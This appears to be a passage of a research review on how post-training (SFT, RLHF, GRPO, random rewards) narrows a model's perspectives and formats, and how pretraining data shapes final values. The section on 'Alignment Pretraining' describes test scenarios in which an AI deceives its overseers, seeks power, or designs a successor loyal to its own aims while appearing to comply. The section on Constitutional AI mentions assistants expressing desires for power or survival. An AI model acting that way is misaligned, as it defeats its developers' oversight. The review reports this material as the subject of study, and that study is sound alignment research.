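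The RLHF figures are less reliable than those for SFT. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the trained models put only 13% of their probability on the two answer letters, so the test compared two answers that the models would rarely have given. When the researchers asked for free text instead, longer training reduced steerability, but a weaker penalty did not. The models with some of the strongest penalties were the least steerable, although their defaults had barely moved towards the trained side. About three in ten free-text answers at a weight of 0.1 were malformed, so some of the lost steerability may be due to general damage to the model.

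All these runs were narrower than commercial post-training, which combines many aims. However, Dierking and colleagues cite a finding by Sorensen and colleagues that released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base versions across a broad set of tasks. The controlled runs make it plausible that one-sided training contributes to that difference.

### Why lost steerability is the worse problem

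A user can correct a narrow default by asking for something else. Someone who wants the case for pacifism can ask for it, and an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products can change them when it learns that the user is vegan. A model that has lost steerability gives its trained answer despite such requests. A user who doesn't already know the other view may not notice, because the answer appears to be the one they asked for.

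Developers also guide finished models with written instructions, which works only if the model can act on principles that its training did not favour. Most users never specify a perspective, so the model's default probably affects more conversations than its steerability does. But developers can change a steerable model's default with a sentence in the system prompt. Once the model is no longer steerable, changing the default requires more training.

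Some resistance to steering is desirable, for instance when a user wants the model to speak as a recruiter for a violent group, but the perspectives in this experiment were harmless. One question was whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open.

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to prevent default collapse during RLHF. The developer chooses a target share $q(s)$ for each perspective $s$ and adds a second penalty for departing from it. The best solution keeps the distribution of answers within each perspective that RLHF would have produced, and changes only how often each perspective appears:

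$$p^*(s) \propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\, q(s)^{\alpha}.$$

Here α lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the strength of the second penalty. If RLHF alone would produce a model that says 98% of the time that some wars are just, and the target is 60%, then α = 0.5 gives about 90%. In two preliminary runs with an approximate version of the method, the KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in one and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the other. Whether the method also preserves steerability remains to be tested.

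### Erased or out of reach

After SFT, Llama-3.1 almost never chose the opposing answer in multiple-choice questions, but it could still argue for the opposing view in free text. At one late checkpoint, it followed the instructions for both sides on only 0.7% of multiple-choice questions. When the researchers removed the options and told it to argue against its training, its answers still leaned towards the requested side, averaging 4.89 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement. The average before training was 6.28, so its ability to argue the requested side in free text also declined, but far less than the multiple-choice score suggests.

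The recognition results support the same conclusion. A model that guessed at random would recognise both sides on about a quarter of the questions, and one that always picked its trained answer would never do so. The trained model recognised both sides on only 11%, so it seems to have often given its trained answer regardless of which view was requested. This looks more like a strong habit than missing knowledge, whereas Dierking and colleagues interpret a failure on both tests as a sign that the model cannot tell which answer matches the requested view.

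Extra training on recognition questions alone quickly restored steerability while leaving the default mostly unchanged. This is the best evidence that the lost perspectives were still accessible, but some of the gain may not be recovery. The recognition and steerability scores both ended higher than before any training, so the extra examples must also have taught the model something about the test. The recognition and steering prompts also have similar wording, which may explain part of the gain.

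A replication with political survey questions complicates the connection between recognising a view and adopting it. It used questions on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans disagree. Before training, the model recognised both sides' views on only 13% of the questions, yet instructions could steer it to both on 46%. Training towards one group raised recognition to 33%, while steerability fell to 31%. A loss of recognition therefore can't explain the fall in steerability on these questions.

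*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) similarly distinguishes two effects of fine-tuning on harmful examples. Training may give more weight to a different version of the assistant, as the persona selection model holds. It may also damage the network's general ability to simulate characters, so that a description of a character influences its writing less. The paper proposes that both happen in emergent misalignment. The quick recovery in the experiment by Dierking and colleagues suggests that their training left most of this ability intact, but they trained on harmless choices, and different data could do more damage.

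### Simulated people in tuned models

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, looked for the narrowing inside the network. They described a person by age and gender, then added education, decision style and background. For each description, they averaged the final-layer activity over the network's answers to a fixed set of questions, then measured how far apart these averages were for different people.

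The average distance between characters shrank with richer descriptions, although one would expect more detail to make characters more distinct. It fell 59%, from 14.38 to 5.90, in an instruction-tuned version of Qwen-72B, and the tuned version of Llama-3.2-90B showed a similar decline. Because both models had already been tuned, these results don't show whether tuning caused the decline.

Distance between activations is only an indirect measure of opinion, since two characters could give similar answers but hold opposite views on war. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore also checked whether groups that disagree in real life disagree when a model plays them. The correlations between real and simulated disagreement were weak or negative. On moral dilemmas, the tuned Llama model's correlation was about −0.30, so groups that disagree more in real life tended to disagree less when the model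 played them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues did not attribute this failure to tuning, and a base model might do no better.

*The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) found that none of eight tuned models reproduced the spread of a human reference population. The models that followed their assigned personas most faithfully exaggerated the differences between people far beyond those found in humans. A highly steerable model can therefore still write a general as a caricature. Further fine-tuning on personas made the simulated population less varied.

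That study left out base models because they don't reliably follow instructions to play a character. A poor result could mean either that the model lacks the character or that it ignored the instruction. One could instead give a base model the start of a document that the character might have written, but then the base and tuned models would receive different prompts.

### When a default looks like a constant

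Suppose a researcher has only a finished assistant and wants to know how many of the base model's characters rejected all war. If the researcher doesn't assign a persona, the assistant's answer reflects only its default one. The obvious next step is to ask it to speak as a soldier, a nun, a history teacher and so on, and count the pacifists.

This count is evidence about the share of pacifists in the base model only if the model still answers as the character it is asked to play. If training has removed that steerability, the soldier and the nun will give the same answer, and the count will be close to zero or 100% whatever the base model contained. The value will then also look like a constant, because it appears whichever character is supposed to be speaking.

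The twelve runs show how misleading this can be. For each contrast, Dierking and colleagues trained copies of the same model on the same questions, at most 254 of them, and changed only the answers. In the contrast between individual and group, one copy then put the individual first on nearly every multiple-choice question, even when told to put the group first, and the other did the reverse. Both values would look like constants on this test, but neither could have come from a constant in the starting model, which followed both instructions on most questions.

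A tuned model that remains steerable is only slightly more informative about the share of the base model's unprompted text that expressed a given perspective. It may write an excellent pacifist on request even if pacifists were rare in that text, because the ability to play a character doesn't depend on how often that character used to appear. To estimate the share, one has to sample the base model itself over a specified mix of texts.

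## Different pretraining data under the same later training

A researcher who pretrains a model from scratch doesn't have to guess what the base model contained, and can build several base models that differ in only one part of their pretraining data, then give them all the same later training. If the finished models differ, that part of the data caused the difference, either directly or by changing how the models responded to later training. Other designs keep the same base model and change the feedback, for instance by giving random rewards or building the reward model on a different base model.

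### Two priors and one reward

Suppose two reference models, A and B, go through RLHF with the same reward and the same β. The ratio formula for the ideal solution applies to both, and when we subtract B's version from A's, the reward terms cancel:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*_A(y_1)}{\pi^*_A(y_2)} - \log\frac{\pi^*_B(y_1)}{\pi^*_B(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_A(y_1)}{\pi_A(y_2)} - \log\frac{\pi_B(y_1)}{\pi_B(y_2)}.$$

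Ideal training preserves the entire difference between the two models in log odds, but the difference in percentages can almost vanish. Suppose that 60% of A's answers and 10% of B's reject all war, that 60% of raters prefer an answer that calls some wars just, and that β is 0.1. After training, 2.5% of A's answers and 0.2% of B's reject all war. The gap has shrunk from 50 percentage points to little more than 2, though A's odds of rejecting all war are still 13.5 times B's. A sample of twenty answers from each model would probably show no difference.

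The formula doesn't cover SFT. "The same later training" can mean the same examples or only the same scoring rule. In SFT and DPO, the models usually learn from a fixed dataset, so A and B train on identical texts and labels. In reinforcement learning, each model writes its own answers, so A and B learn from different examples even though the scoring rule is the same.

### Three formats for a sum

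Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained small models with 150 million or 1 billion parameters on known mixtures of mathematical text. Almost every mixture included two large collections of ordinary mathematical documents and code. The researchers then added worked problems from up to three sources, each with its own format:

- TinyGSM has 12.3 million problems, each solved by a Python function that always has the same name.
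- OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million problems, solved with code between a distinctive pair of tags.
- OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million problems, solved in ordinary prose.

The base models skipped SFT and went straight into reinforcement learning with PPO on grade-school math problems from GSM8K, with one point for a correct final answer and none for a wrong one. Because the two code formats leave unmistakable marks, a program can count how many answers imitate each source at any point in training. It counts every answer without those marks as prose, so the prose category also includes answers with no recognisable format.

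The reward took no account of format. Even so, the PPO runs generally ended with almost all answers in a single one, and the 150M models often got there within the first pass through the questions. These were the winners:

| Worked problems in pretraining | Winner at 150M | Winner at 1B |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM | – |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | TinyGSM | Prose |
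| All three | TinyGSM | Prose |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 repeated 4 times | TinyGSM | OpenMathInstruct1 |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 repeated 8 times | OpenMathInstruct1 | – |

### Neither the commonest nor the most accurate

Reinforcement learning can make one format dominant even when the base model used another more often. With OpenMathInstruct1 repeated four times, a 150M base model was trained on 7.2 million solutions from that dataset and 12.3 million from TinyGSM. It answered in the OpenMathInstruct1 format 62% of the time and in the TinyGSM format 28% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the TinyGSM format, which was more common in the training data, became dominant.

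Zhao and colleagues report that the winner was usually the format with the highest accuracy at the start. This fairly describes the 150M runs, but the most accurate format in those runs was TinyGSM, so they are close to one case repeated several times. The pattern failed when the researchers doubled the OpenMathInstruct1 data from four passes to eight. The base model's mix of formats hardly changed and TinyGSM answers were still more accurate, but OpenMathInstruct1 won, and the finished model did worse on the problems than the one from the four-pass mixture. The pattern also failed in the 1B model trained on all three sources, where prose won even though it was the rarest format at the start and less accurate than TinyGSM.

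Some arithmetic helps explain why one format takes over. Suppose a model can change how often it uses each format but can't tell in advance which answers will be right. Each format's average reward is then its accuracy. At β = 0.001, the default setting in these experiments, a lead of five percentage points multiplies a format's odds by $e^{50}$, and the other format disappears. If the model could instead pick out the correct answers perfectly, each format would keep a share proportional to its number of correct answers. For example, if OpenMathInstruct1 made up 62% of answers and was right 15% of the time, while TinyGSM made up 28% and was right 30% of the time (the accuracies are invented), the final split would be about 53 to 47.

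The PPO runs look much more like the first case. Expert iteration, which Zhao and colleagues also tried, resembles the second. It collects a model's correct answers, fine-tunes the original base model on them and repeats. This method shifted the formats only mildly and gave lower accuracy than PPO. So with the same base model and the same test of correctness, PPO produced near-total collapse while expert iteration produced a mixture of formats.

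Both calculations treat accuracy as fixed, but training improves it, and a format that starts behind could overtake by improving faster. Zhao and colleagues suspect something similar happens in the 1B model, where the larger size gives more capacity to solve problems correctly in prose. The eight-pass run needs another explanation, since the format that won there led to a worse result. One possible explanation is the advantage that Sinha and colleagues derived for common answers. If the two formats have shares of 62% and 28% and accuracies of 26% and 28%, respectively, and the remaining 10% of answers are always wrong, their equation shows the more common format gaining on the more accurate one at first. If practice then improves whichever format the model uses most, the early lead could become permanent, though nobody has checked whether this happened.

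### The losers and a stronger penalty

Zhao and colleagues also ran PPO with a penalty ten times as strong, β = 0.01. The 150M model pretrained on the mixture of all three sources still favoured TinyGSM but kept some prose answers, and its single-attempt accuracy was about the same. The simple calculation above correctly predicts the direction of this change, since the factor for a five-point lead falls from $e^{50}$ to $e^{5}$, or about 150. The size of the factor is only a rough guide because the training software also rescaled the rewards. Removing the penalty altogether made little difference compared with 0.001, which suggests that the default was already too weak to have much effect.

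The value of β alone doesn't predict what will survive, either. Under GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each answer against others to the same question, the model converged on TinyGSM even with β at 0.01. The researchers think this is because their GRPO code puts the penalty in a different part of the calculation.

They used pass@64, the share of problems for which at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct, to measure the harm from losing formats. With the weak penalty, pass@64 fell slightly by the end of training, even though single-attempt accuracy rose a lot. With the stronger penalty, it held steady. Pass@64 can fall while single-attempt accuracy rises because rare successes contribute so much to it. If a base model solves a problem only 2% of the time, it has a 73% chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts. If all those successes were in prose, a model that no longer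 writes prose will fail the problem every time.

A smaller result from Zhao and colleagues may matter more for values than the competition between formats. They pretrained a model only on TinyGSM, whose functions open with a note that repeats the question in either single or double quotation marks. The base model used both kinds, but during reinforcement learning it settled on one. The program runs equally well with either, so the reward did not depend on the choice, and the narrowing was a side effect of training.

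### From formats to opinions

These experiments show that models trained with identical rewards can turn out differently if their pretraining differed, and that the format that came to dominate was one the model had learned in pretraining. A trait can also dominate a finished model without having been the base model's usual behaviour, as when prose at 1B went from the rarest format to the dominant one.

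The same effect might occur with opinions instead of formats, but this is a conjecture, because the real sources contain hardly any opinions and Zhao and colleagues didn't measure any. Suppose everyone who wrote for TinyGSM was a pacifist and had slipped a remark about war into each solution. Reinforcement learning on math problems might then have produced a pacifist model, even without any reward for pacifism. The persona selection model would lead us to expect this, because a speaker's habits occur together.

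The analogy is also weak for a more basic reason. Format affects whether an answer is correct, so a reward for correctness can favour one format over another. A model's view about war doesn't affect whether it gets a sum right, and questions about war itself have no answer key. Formats are also easy to select because the first few tokens of an answer usually settle which one it uses. A model can't write half a solution in each format, but it can give answers that favour pacifism on some questions and to some degree. To learn whether opinions from pretraining survive later training, researchers have to vary the pretraining text that bears on those opinions and then measure the opinions at the end.

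### Pretraining text about AI systems

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this for one family of values, those that govern how an AI system behaves when its own interests conflict with those of the people in charge of it. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of better material in a closing stage called midtraining. They hypothesized that if the training text about AI mostly portrays it as treacherous, models learn to predict that an AI assistant will be treacherous, and behave accordingly.

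The four main versions differed in their pretraining data. The unfiltered model was trained on the ordinary data. For the filtered model, a blocklist removed about 9% of the web documents, mainly those that discussed AI or portrayed other non-human minds as evil. The other two models were trained on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions. The AI systems choose well in one model's synthetic documents and badly in the other's.

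The test consists of 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' specification, or loyal to the AI's own aims while appearing to comply. The researchers wrote synthetic documents for 2,671 of the scenarios, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario. They held out the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would extend beyond the situations in the documents.

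All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO on Olmo 3's published data. The table shows how often they chose the misaligned option in the first group of scenarios. Two rows are for models trained on the synthetic documents only in an extra billion tokens at the end of pretraining. Every prompt included a statement that the model was an AI.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model | After SFT and DPO |
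|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Good conduct added throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Good conduct added at the end | 0.9% | 14.4% |
| Bad conduct added throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Bad conduct added at the end | 73.5% | 47.5% |

### How much of the difference survived

Before post-training, the model whose pretraining data included text about good conduct throughout was 35.5 points below the unfiltered model. Afterwards it was 28.6 points below, so about four-fifths of the gap remained. On the held-out scenarios, the gap was similar, at 33.7 points before and 29.2 after. The size of the remaining gap depended somewhat on the system prompt. When the prompt described a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the rates were 33.5% for the unfiltered model and 9.3% for the other, and about two-thirds of the original gap remained. Without any description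 of the assistant, about three-fifths remained.

The odds ratio fell from about 8 to about 5, whereas it would have stayed the same if training had followed the formula for two priors. Real post-training therefore seems to have removed some of the difference that ideal RLHF would have kept, though this check is crude because the percentages are averages over thousands of scenarios.

The model that had read about bad conduct throughout pretraining is much harder to explain. It started 6 points worse than the unfiltered model and ended 14 points better, but the formula never reverses the order of two models. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear idea of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. However, adding the same kind of documents at the end of pretraining left the finished model worse than the unfiltered one. The researchers trained each version only once, so chance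 could explain these results. The small error bars come from rewording the prompts and don't show how much results would vary between training runs.

The survival of the gap is also weaker evidence of a lasting disposition than it seems, because a disposition can easily outlast training that is about something else. Post-training included little about the behavior being tested, and the unfiltered model's score moved by less than 4 points. As Tice and colleagues point out, the safety examples in the Olmo data are mostly about users who want help with something harmful, while the scenarios are about an AI that deceives its overseers or seeks power.

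Their personality tests fit this reading. Before post-training, the documents about good conduct lowered scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy on questions such as whether it is all right to ruin a business rival in revenge. Post-training removed most of these differences. Ordinary assistant data presumably includes plenty of advice on how to treat other people but little on how to design one's successor.

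It's also unclear how general a value the documents taught, because each one showed an AI in the kind of dilemma that the test contains. When Tice and colleagues used fiction instead, including classic novels rewritten to include a loyal AI companion, the benefit was far smaller. They suggest that too much of the text in stories is plot, or that models of this size can't generalize from everyday kindness to restraint when the stakes are high. The documents changed how the base model portrays an AI character by default, but the test doesn't show how other characters would have behaved.

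The researchers also tested the published 7B version of Olmo 3, which scored 13.6% without their synthetic documents. Its pretraining and final training stages differed from those of their own models, so the comparison can't isolate a cause. But a low score evidently doesn't require special documents about AI, and the unfiltered model's 41% may not be typical of models this size.

### One persona's comments throughout pretraining

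*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracks models' opinions through post-training. It leaves separating the effects of pretraining to future work and cites Minder and colleagues as an early exploration. Their study is closer to values in the ordinary sense because it tests how models trade one good against another.

Minder and colleagues used another model to write short first-person comments on web pages from the point of view of someone who holds the principles in a constitution, a written list of principles. The comments average 53 tokens and make up about half a percent of the training text. They appear in about 10% of documents, which are half harmful and half benign by volume. One group of 3-billion-parameter models trained on the comments throughout pretraining, another model trained on them only during midtraining, and the controls never trained on them.

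All the models then received the same SFT on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant's replies expressed the same constitution, so even the controls were taught the intended values. None of the models received preference training.

The finished models chose between two courses of action in moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can keep getting the drug. The researchers used many such choices to rank 16 values. Truthfulness and justice ranked highest for the models trained on the comments from the start. Learning and creativity ranked highest for the controls and for the model trained on the comments only at the end. Training on the comments from the start also reduced risky choices by about 18 points compared with an ordinary model.

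In smaller models, with 1.7 billion parameters and a fifth of the pretraining text, the reduction was only about 2 points and the rankings all looked like the controls'. Minder and colleagues conclude that the benefit grows with scale. It may, but two sizes with one run per recipe are weak evidence of a trend. The scores also come from the probabilities of answer letters, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they write freely.

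For their most convincing test of where a trait came from, they picked an article of the constitution, deleted every SFT example that cited it, trained on the rest, and then asked questions to which the article was relevant. The control model never cited the missing article, which it had never seen. The model with comments throughout pretraining still cited such articles 21% as often as it did after the full SFT, and those citations can only have come from pretraining. This test identifies the source more clearly than any comparison of overall scores, although citing a principle is easier than acting on it.

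### The later training decides what shows

When Minder and colleagues ran SFT with the original replies from the public datasets, which weren't in the persona's voice, most of the special benefit on the moral dilemmas disappeared. They call the missing step persona binding, in which post-training attaches the assistant to the character from pretraining. A value from pretraining can therefore be present in a network without appearing in the assistant. Once the SFT replies matched the persona, the mix of topics mattered much less. Raising the share of safety examples from zero to 60% had little effect on the moral choices.

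*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) gives a second example of this dependence. It instilled compassion for animals in models during midtraining, then trained them further on either general helpfulness or coding. Helpfulness training eroded the compassion while coding training preserved it, and this held across two datasets and two training methods. One would expect this if later training mostly overwrites the values it touches on.

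Researchers still disagree about how early in training the text has to appear. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites safety research in which behaviours learned in pretraining were harder to remove than those learned in post-training. Minder and colleagues found that comments added only in midtraining didn't change the ranking of values. But Tice and colleagues got most of their effect from documents added in the last 1% of pretraining, although a smaller proportion of it survived post-training than when the documents were present throughout. These results may conflict because the texts differed. A model can learn almost exactly what to choose in the test from a document about an AI that declines to deceive its overseers, but it has to infer a general principle from millions of comments on unrelated pages. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of text at the same points in training.

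Minder and colleagues draw the strongest conclusion, that post-training can't install values a model did not learn in pretraining. This is nearly impossible to refute for familiar values. Dierking and colleagues seemed to install values when they used SFT to push copies of one model to opposite sides of the same cultural contrasts, but a defender of the claim could reply that the pretraining text already contained people on both sides and that SFT only chose between them. The claim is easier to test with a principle that appears nowhere in ordinary text, such as an invented rule. The deleted articles were a test of that kind for pretraining. The converse test would be to teach an invented rule only in post-training and measure how far it spreads.

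None of these studies took base models with different known values through RLHF. Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning but tracked output formats, and the two experiments on values used fixed training datasets. A change in the base model's prior could have a larger effect in RLHF than in SFT or DPO, because RLHF raters judge only what the model itself writes.

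## Rewards that carry little or no information

The studies of pretraining data varied the base model and kept the later training the same. The opposite design keeps the base model the same and removes the information from the feedback. If rewards are assigned by coin flip, no raters are involved, so a trait that becomes more common after training can't have come from them.

Random rewards work like the placebo in a drug trial. A model trained on them answers the same prompts and goes through the same number of updates as a model trained on real rewards, but the rewards carry no information about its answers. The change in this model during training shows the effect of the procedure, and the difference between it and the normally trained model shows the effect of the feedback's content. In the ideal formula for RLHF, answers with equal rewards keep their original relative probabilities, so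 a placebo should have no effect, but it seemed to have a large one in at least one family of models.

### Random rewards and better mathematics

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, using GRPO with no KL penalty. The model wrote 16 answers to each training problem, and each answer earned one point or none. The researchers varied only the rule for awarding the point. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

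| Reward | What earns the point | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The answer the model gave most often before training | 27.1 |
| Wrong label | A common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

Only the random reward carries no information. The format reward teaches the model to present its answer properly, and the wrong labels also carry some information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of these labels were close to the right answer, and that a program can match an answer to a label only if it can read the answer. The random reward still improved the model when each answer had only a one in a thousand chance of earning a point, though the speed of improvement varied with that chance. Nothing changed when no answer could earn a point.

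The same rewards helped other model families much less. Llama 3 and Olmo 2 models mostly stayed the same or got worse unless the reward was related to correctness.

Shao and colleagues found a habit that could explain the difference, which they call code reasoning. In 65% of its answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote a Python program and then predicted its output, although it could not run the code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with about 28% for answers in ordinary prose. Random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

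The shift to code accounts for about half of the gain. If accuracy within each style had stayed the same, moving from 65% code to 95.6% would have raised overall accuracy from 49.4% to 59.5%, about 10 of the 21 points gained. The rest must come from better answers within each style, or from switches on the problems where code helped most.

Other tests also suggest that the habit helps cause the gains. Making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15 points without any training, but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6. When only answers without code could earn the format reward, the Qwen model stopped improving. But the wrong-label reward still improved its MATH-500 score under the same restriction, so code can't explain all of the gains.

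A model's habit can be common without being useful. One Olmo 2 model that had gone through SFT wrote code in 98% of its answers, and 21% of those answers were right, compared with 40% of its prose answers. Training that strengthens whatever is common would make this model worse. An opinion that appears in 65% of a base model's answers could grow as the code did, whether or not anyone would endorse it.

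### How clipping could favour likely answers

GRPO uses the scores to adjust the model's probabilities. For each problem, it subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's advantage. Tokens become more likely if they are in an answer with a positive advantage and less likely if they are in one with a negative advantage. When a coin flip sets the score, the score doesn't depend on the answer, so every answer's advantage is zero on average. Without other effects, the probabilities would drift in no consistent direction.

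With clipping, the upward and downward pushes no longer cancel. To save computation, the training program usually makes several updates from one batch of answers. It tracks the ratio between each token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote the batch. The program stops pushing a rewarded token up once its probability has risen by more than 20%, and stops pushing a penalised token down once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. It can still push a token that has risen that far back down, or one that has fallen that far back up.

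| Token's probability since the batch began | Push from rewarded answers | Push from penalised answers | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up by more than 20% | None | Down | Down |
| Within 20% | Up | Down | Zero |
| Down by more than 20% | Up | None | Up |

The effect described so far only pulls the model back towards its starting point. Shao and colleagues use an example to argue that it also favours likely tokens. With a clipping limit of 20%, a token that starts with a probability of 0.85 would have to pass 1.02 before the downward push began, which is impossible, so it can rise freely. A token that starts at 0.02 meets the downward push at 0.024. Any token that starts above about 0.83 has no effective ceiling, although clipping still protects it from large falls. Rare tokens are limited in both directions, so the common tokens should gain over many batches.

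The last step is less secure than the others. If the common token's probability rises from 0.85 to 0.89, the combined probability of its alternatives falls from 0.15 to 0.11, a drop of more than a quarter, and clipping then pushes them back up. Whether the common token gains overall depends on how these effects balance. Shao and colleagues called the idea a conjecture in the first version of their paper, but they present it as the explanation in their revised abstract of February 2026.

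They also tested this by removing clipping in three ways. The average probability of the model's own tokens and the share of code both rose steadily with clipping, but neither did so reliably without it. Some unclipped runs with other random seeds still improved a lot, apparently by luck.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Exploration vs Exploitation* and found almost the reverse. In their runs on the same model, accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. They conclude that clipping provides no useful learning signal.

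The size comparison is not decisive, because a steady bias adds up over many updates. Random pushes tend to cancel, so their total typically grows only with the square root of the number of updates. A steady push one-seventeenth the size of a random one would therefore have the same cumulative effect after about 300 updates. The repeated runs are the stronger evidence against the original explanation.

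Another of their results matters more for mode collapse than the dispute about accuracy. Under random rewards, the entropy of the model's answers fell steadily with clipping and could rise without it. So a common training algorithm made a model's answers less varied even though the feedback contained no preference.

Chen and colleagues attribute the gains in accuracy to the strength of the model. If $n$ of $G$ answers are right, coin-flip rewards lose on average $n(G-n)/G$ units of the push that correct rewards would have given to the right answers. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 units when half are right and 1.75 when 14 are right, so a strong model loses less. But the loss is also 1.75 when only 2 are right, so a weak model can lose just as little. The formula also measures only the shortfall from correct rewards, so it may explain why coin-flip rewards do a strong model little harm, but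 not why the model improves.

### Had the model seen the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed another explanation, that Qwen had seen the test problems during pretraining. They gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's rate of exact completion fell to zero.

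The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve the model, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged it.

Some of Shao and colleagues' scores fit this account. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 problems, which were written after the models' training data ended, rewards other than correct ones changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage.

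Wu and colleagues also found that the usual chat formatting lowers the Qwen base model's accuracy. Much of the apparent gain from training only returned the model to the accuracy it had without that formatting. A placebo study therefore needs a baseline measured with a suitable prompt, or it may count recovery from a poor prompt as an effect of training.

In reply, Chen and colleagues point to a version of Llama trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, which also improved under random rewards. Without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% before training broke down. They acknowledge that its base model and teacher also show contamination on MATH-500. Their better counterexample is a smaller Qwen mathematics model, which may have seen the same test problems but gained much less, so contamination alone evidently doesn't guarantee a large gain.

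In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined the dispute using newly generated problems and Olmo 2, whose developers publish intermediate versions. They compared a checkpoint from the end of pretraining with one from 5 billion tokens into midtraining. They had each checkpoint produce a set of answers, then trained both checkpoints on both sets with identical random rewards.

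| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy at start | Average gain (points) | Best of 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Midtraining | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Midtraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Midtraining | Midtraining | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The 80% score is startling, but it comes from a single run. The other 15 runs gained less than half a point each on average, so that run accounts for almost all of the 4.5-point average gain in its row. Choosing the best run by its test score also reintroduces information from the correct answers. The last row is more convincing because one lucky run can't produce an average gain of 13.7 points.

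Even if one ignores the best runs, the design shows that the effect depends partly on the model being trained. Two models changed by different amounts after training on the same texts with the same coin flips. The effect also depends on the answers, since both checkpoints gained more from the set that the midtraining checkpoint had written.

The prompt also affected the result. A slightly later checkpoint was trained on questions made of random tokens, with or without an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. With the instruction, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%, while without it every measurement stayed between 14.5% and 23%. There was no problem to solve, but the instruction presumably led the model to write as it does when solving mathematics problems, and the random updates could then strengthen that way of writing.

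*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, calls the question open because the studies differ in models, prompts and clipping. Under each of the main explanations, the training brings out something the model acquired in pretraining, whether code reasoning, memorised answers or general mathematical strength. The explanations differ over which of these it brings out and how much of the result is luck.

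### One broad principle and an AI judge

Feedback can also carry little information without being random. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method replaces human raters with an AI model that compares answers according to written principles. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked how short the list of principles could be and reduced it to roughly one idea, that the assistant should do what is best for humanity.

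In the part of their study that targeted particular traits, a partly trained assistant wrote two answers to each question. A judge model then received a principle and both answers as a multiple-choice question. The judge was in effect a base model, since it had been pretrained but not fine-tuned, and its prompt included some sample judgements. The researchers used the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" to train a preference model, which supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. For the broad version, they replaced the trait-specific principles with general ones.

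The phrase "best for humanity" doesn't mention insults, illegal advice or whether an assistant may wish to avoid being switched off, so the judge had to supply its own views on these, which were fairly conventional. The resulting preference model was only slightly worse at discouraging stated desires for power or survival than one trained against those traits, and it detected ordinary harmful content better than a model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers rated the finished assistant almost as harmless as one trained with more detailed principles. Only larger models could recognise many of the subtler traits.

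The principle contained more information than its summary suggests. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which reuses the idea as a baseline for robots, lists nine lightly rephrased versions from the original study. They include putting humanity's good before one's own interests and posing no threat to humanity. A judge that reads these hardly needs values of its own to reject an answer that expresses a desire for power. The assistant had also learned from human judgements of helpfulness before this training, and continued to during it.

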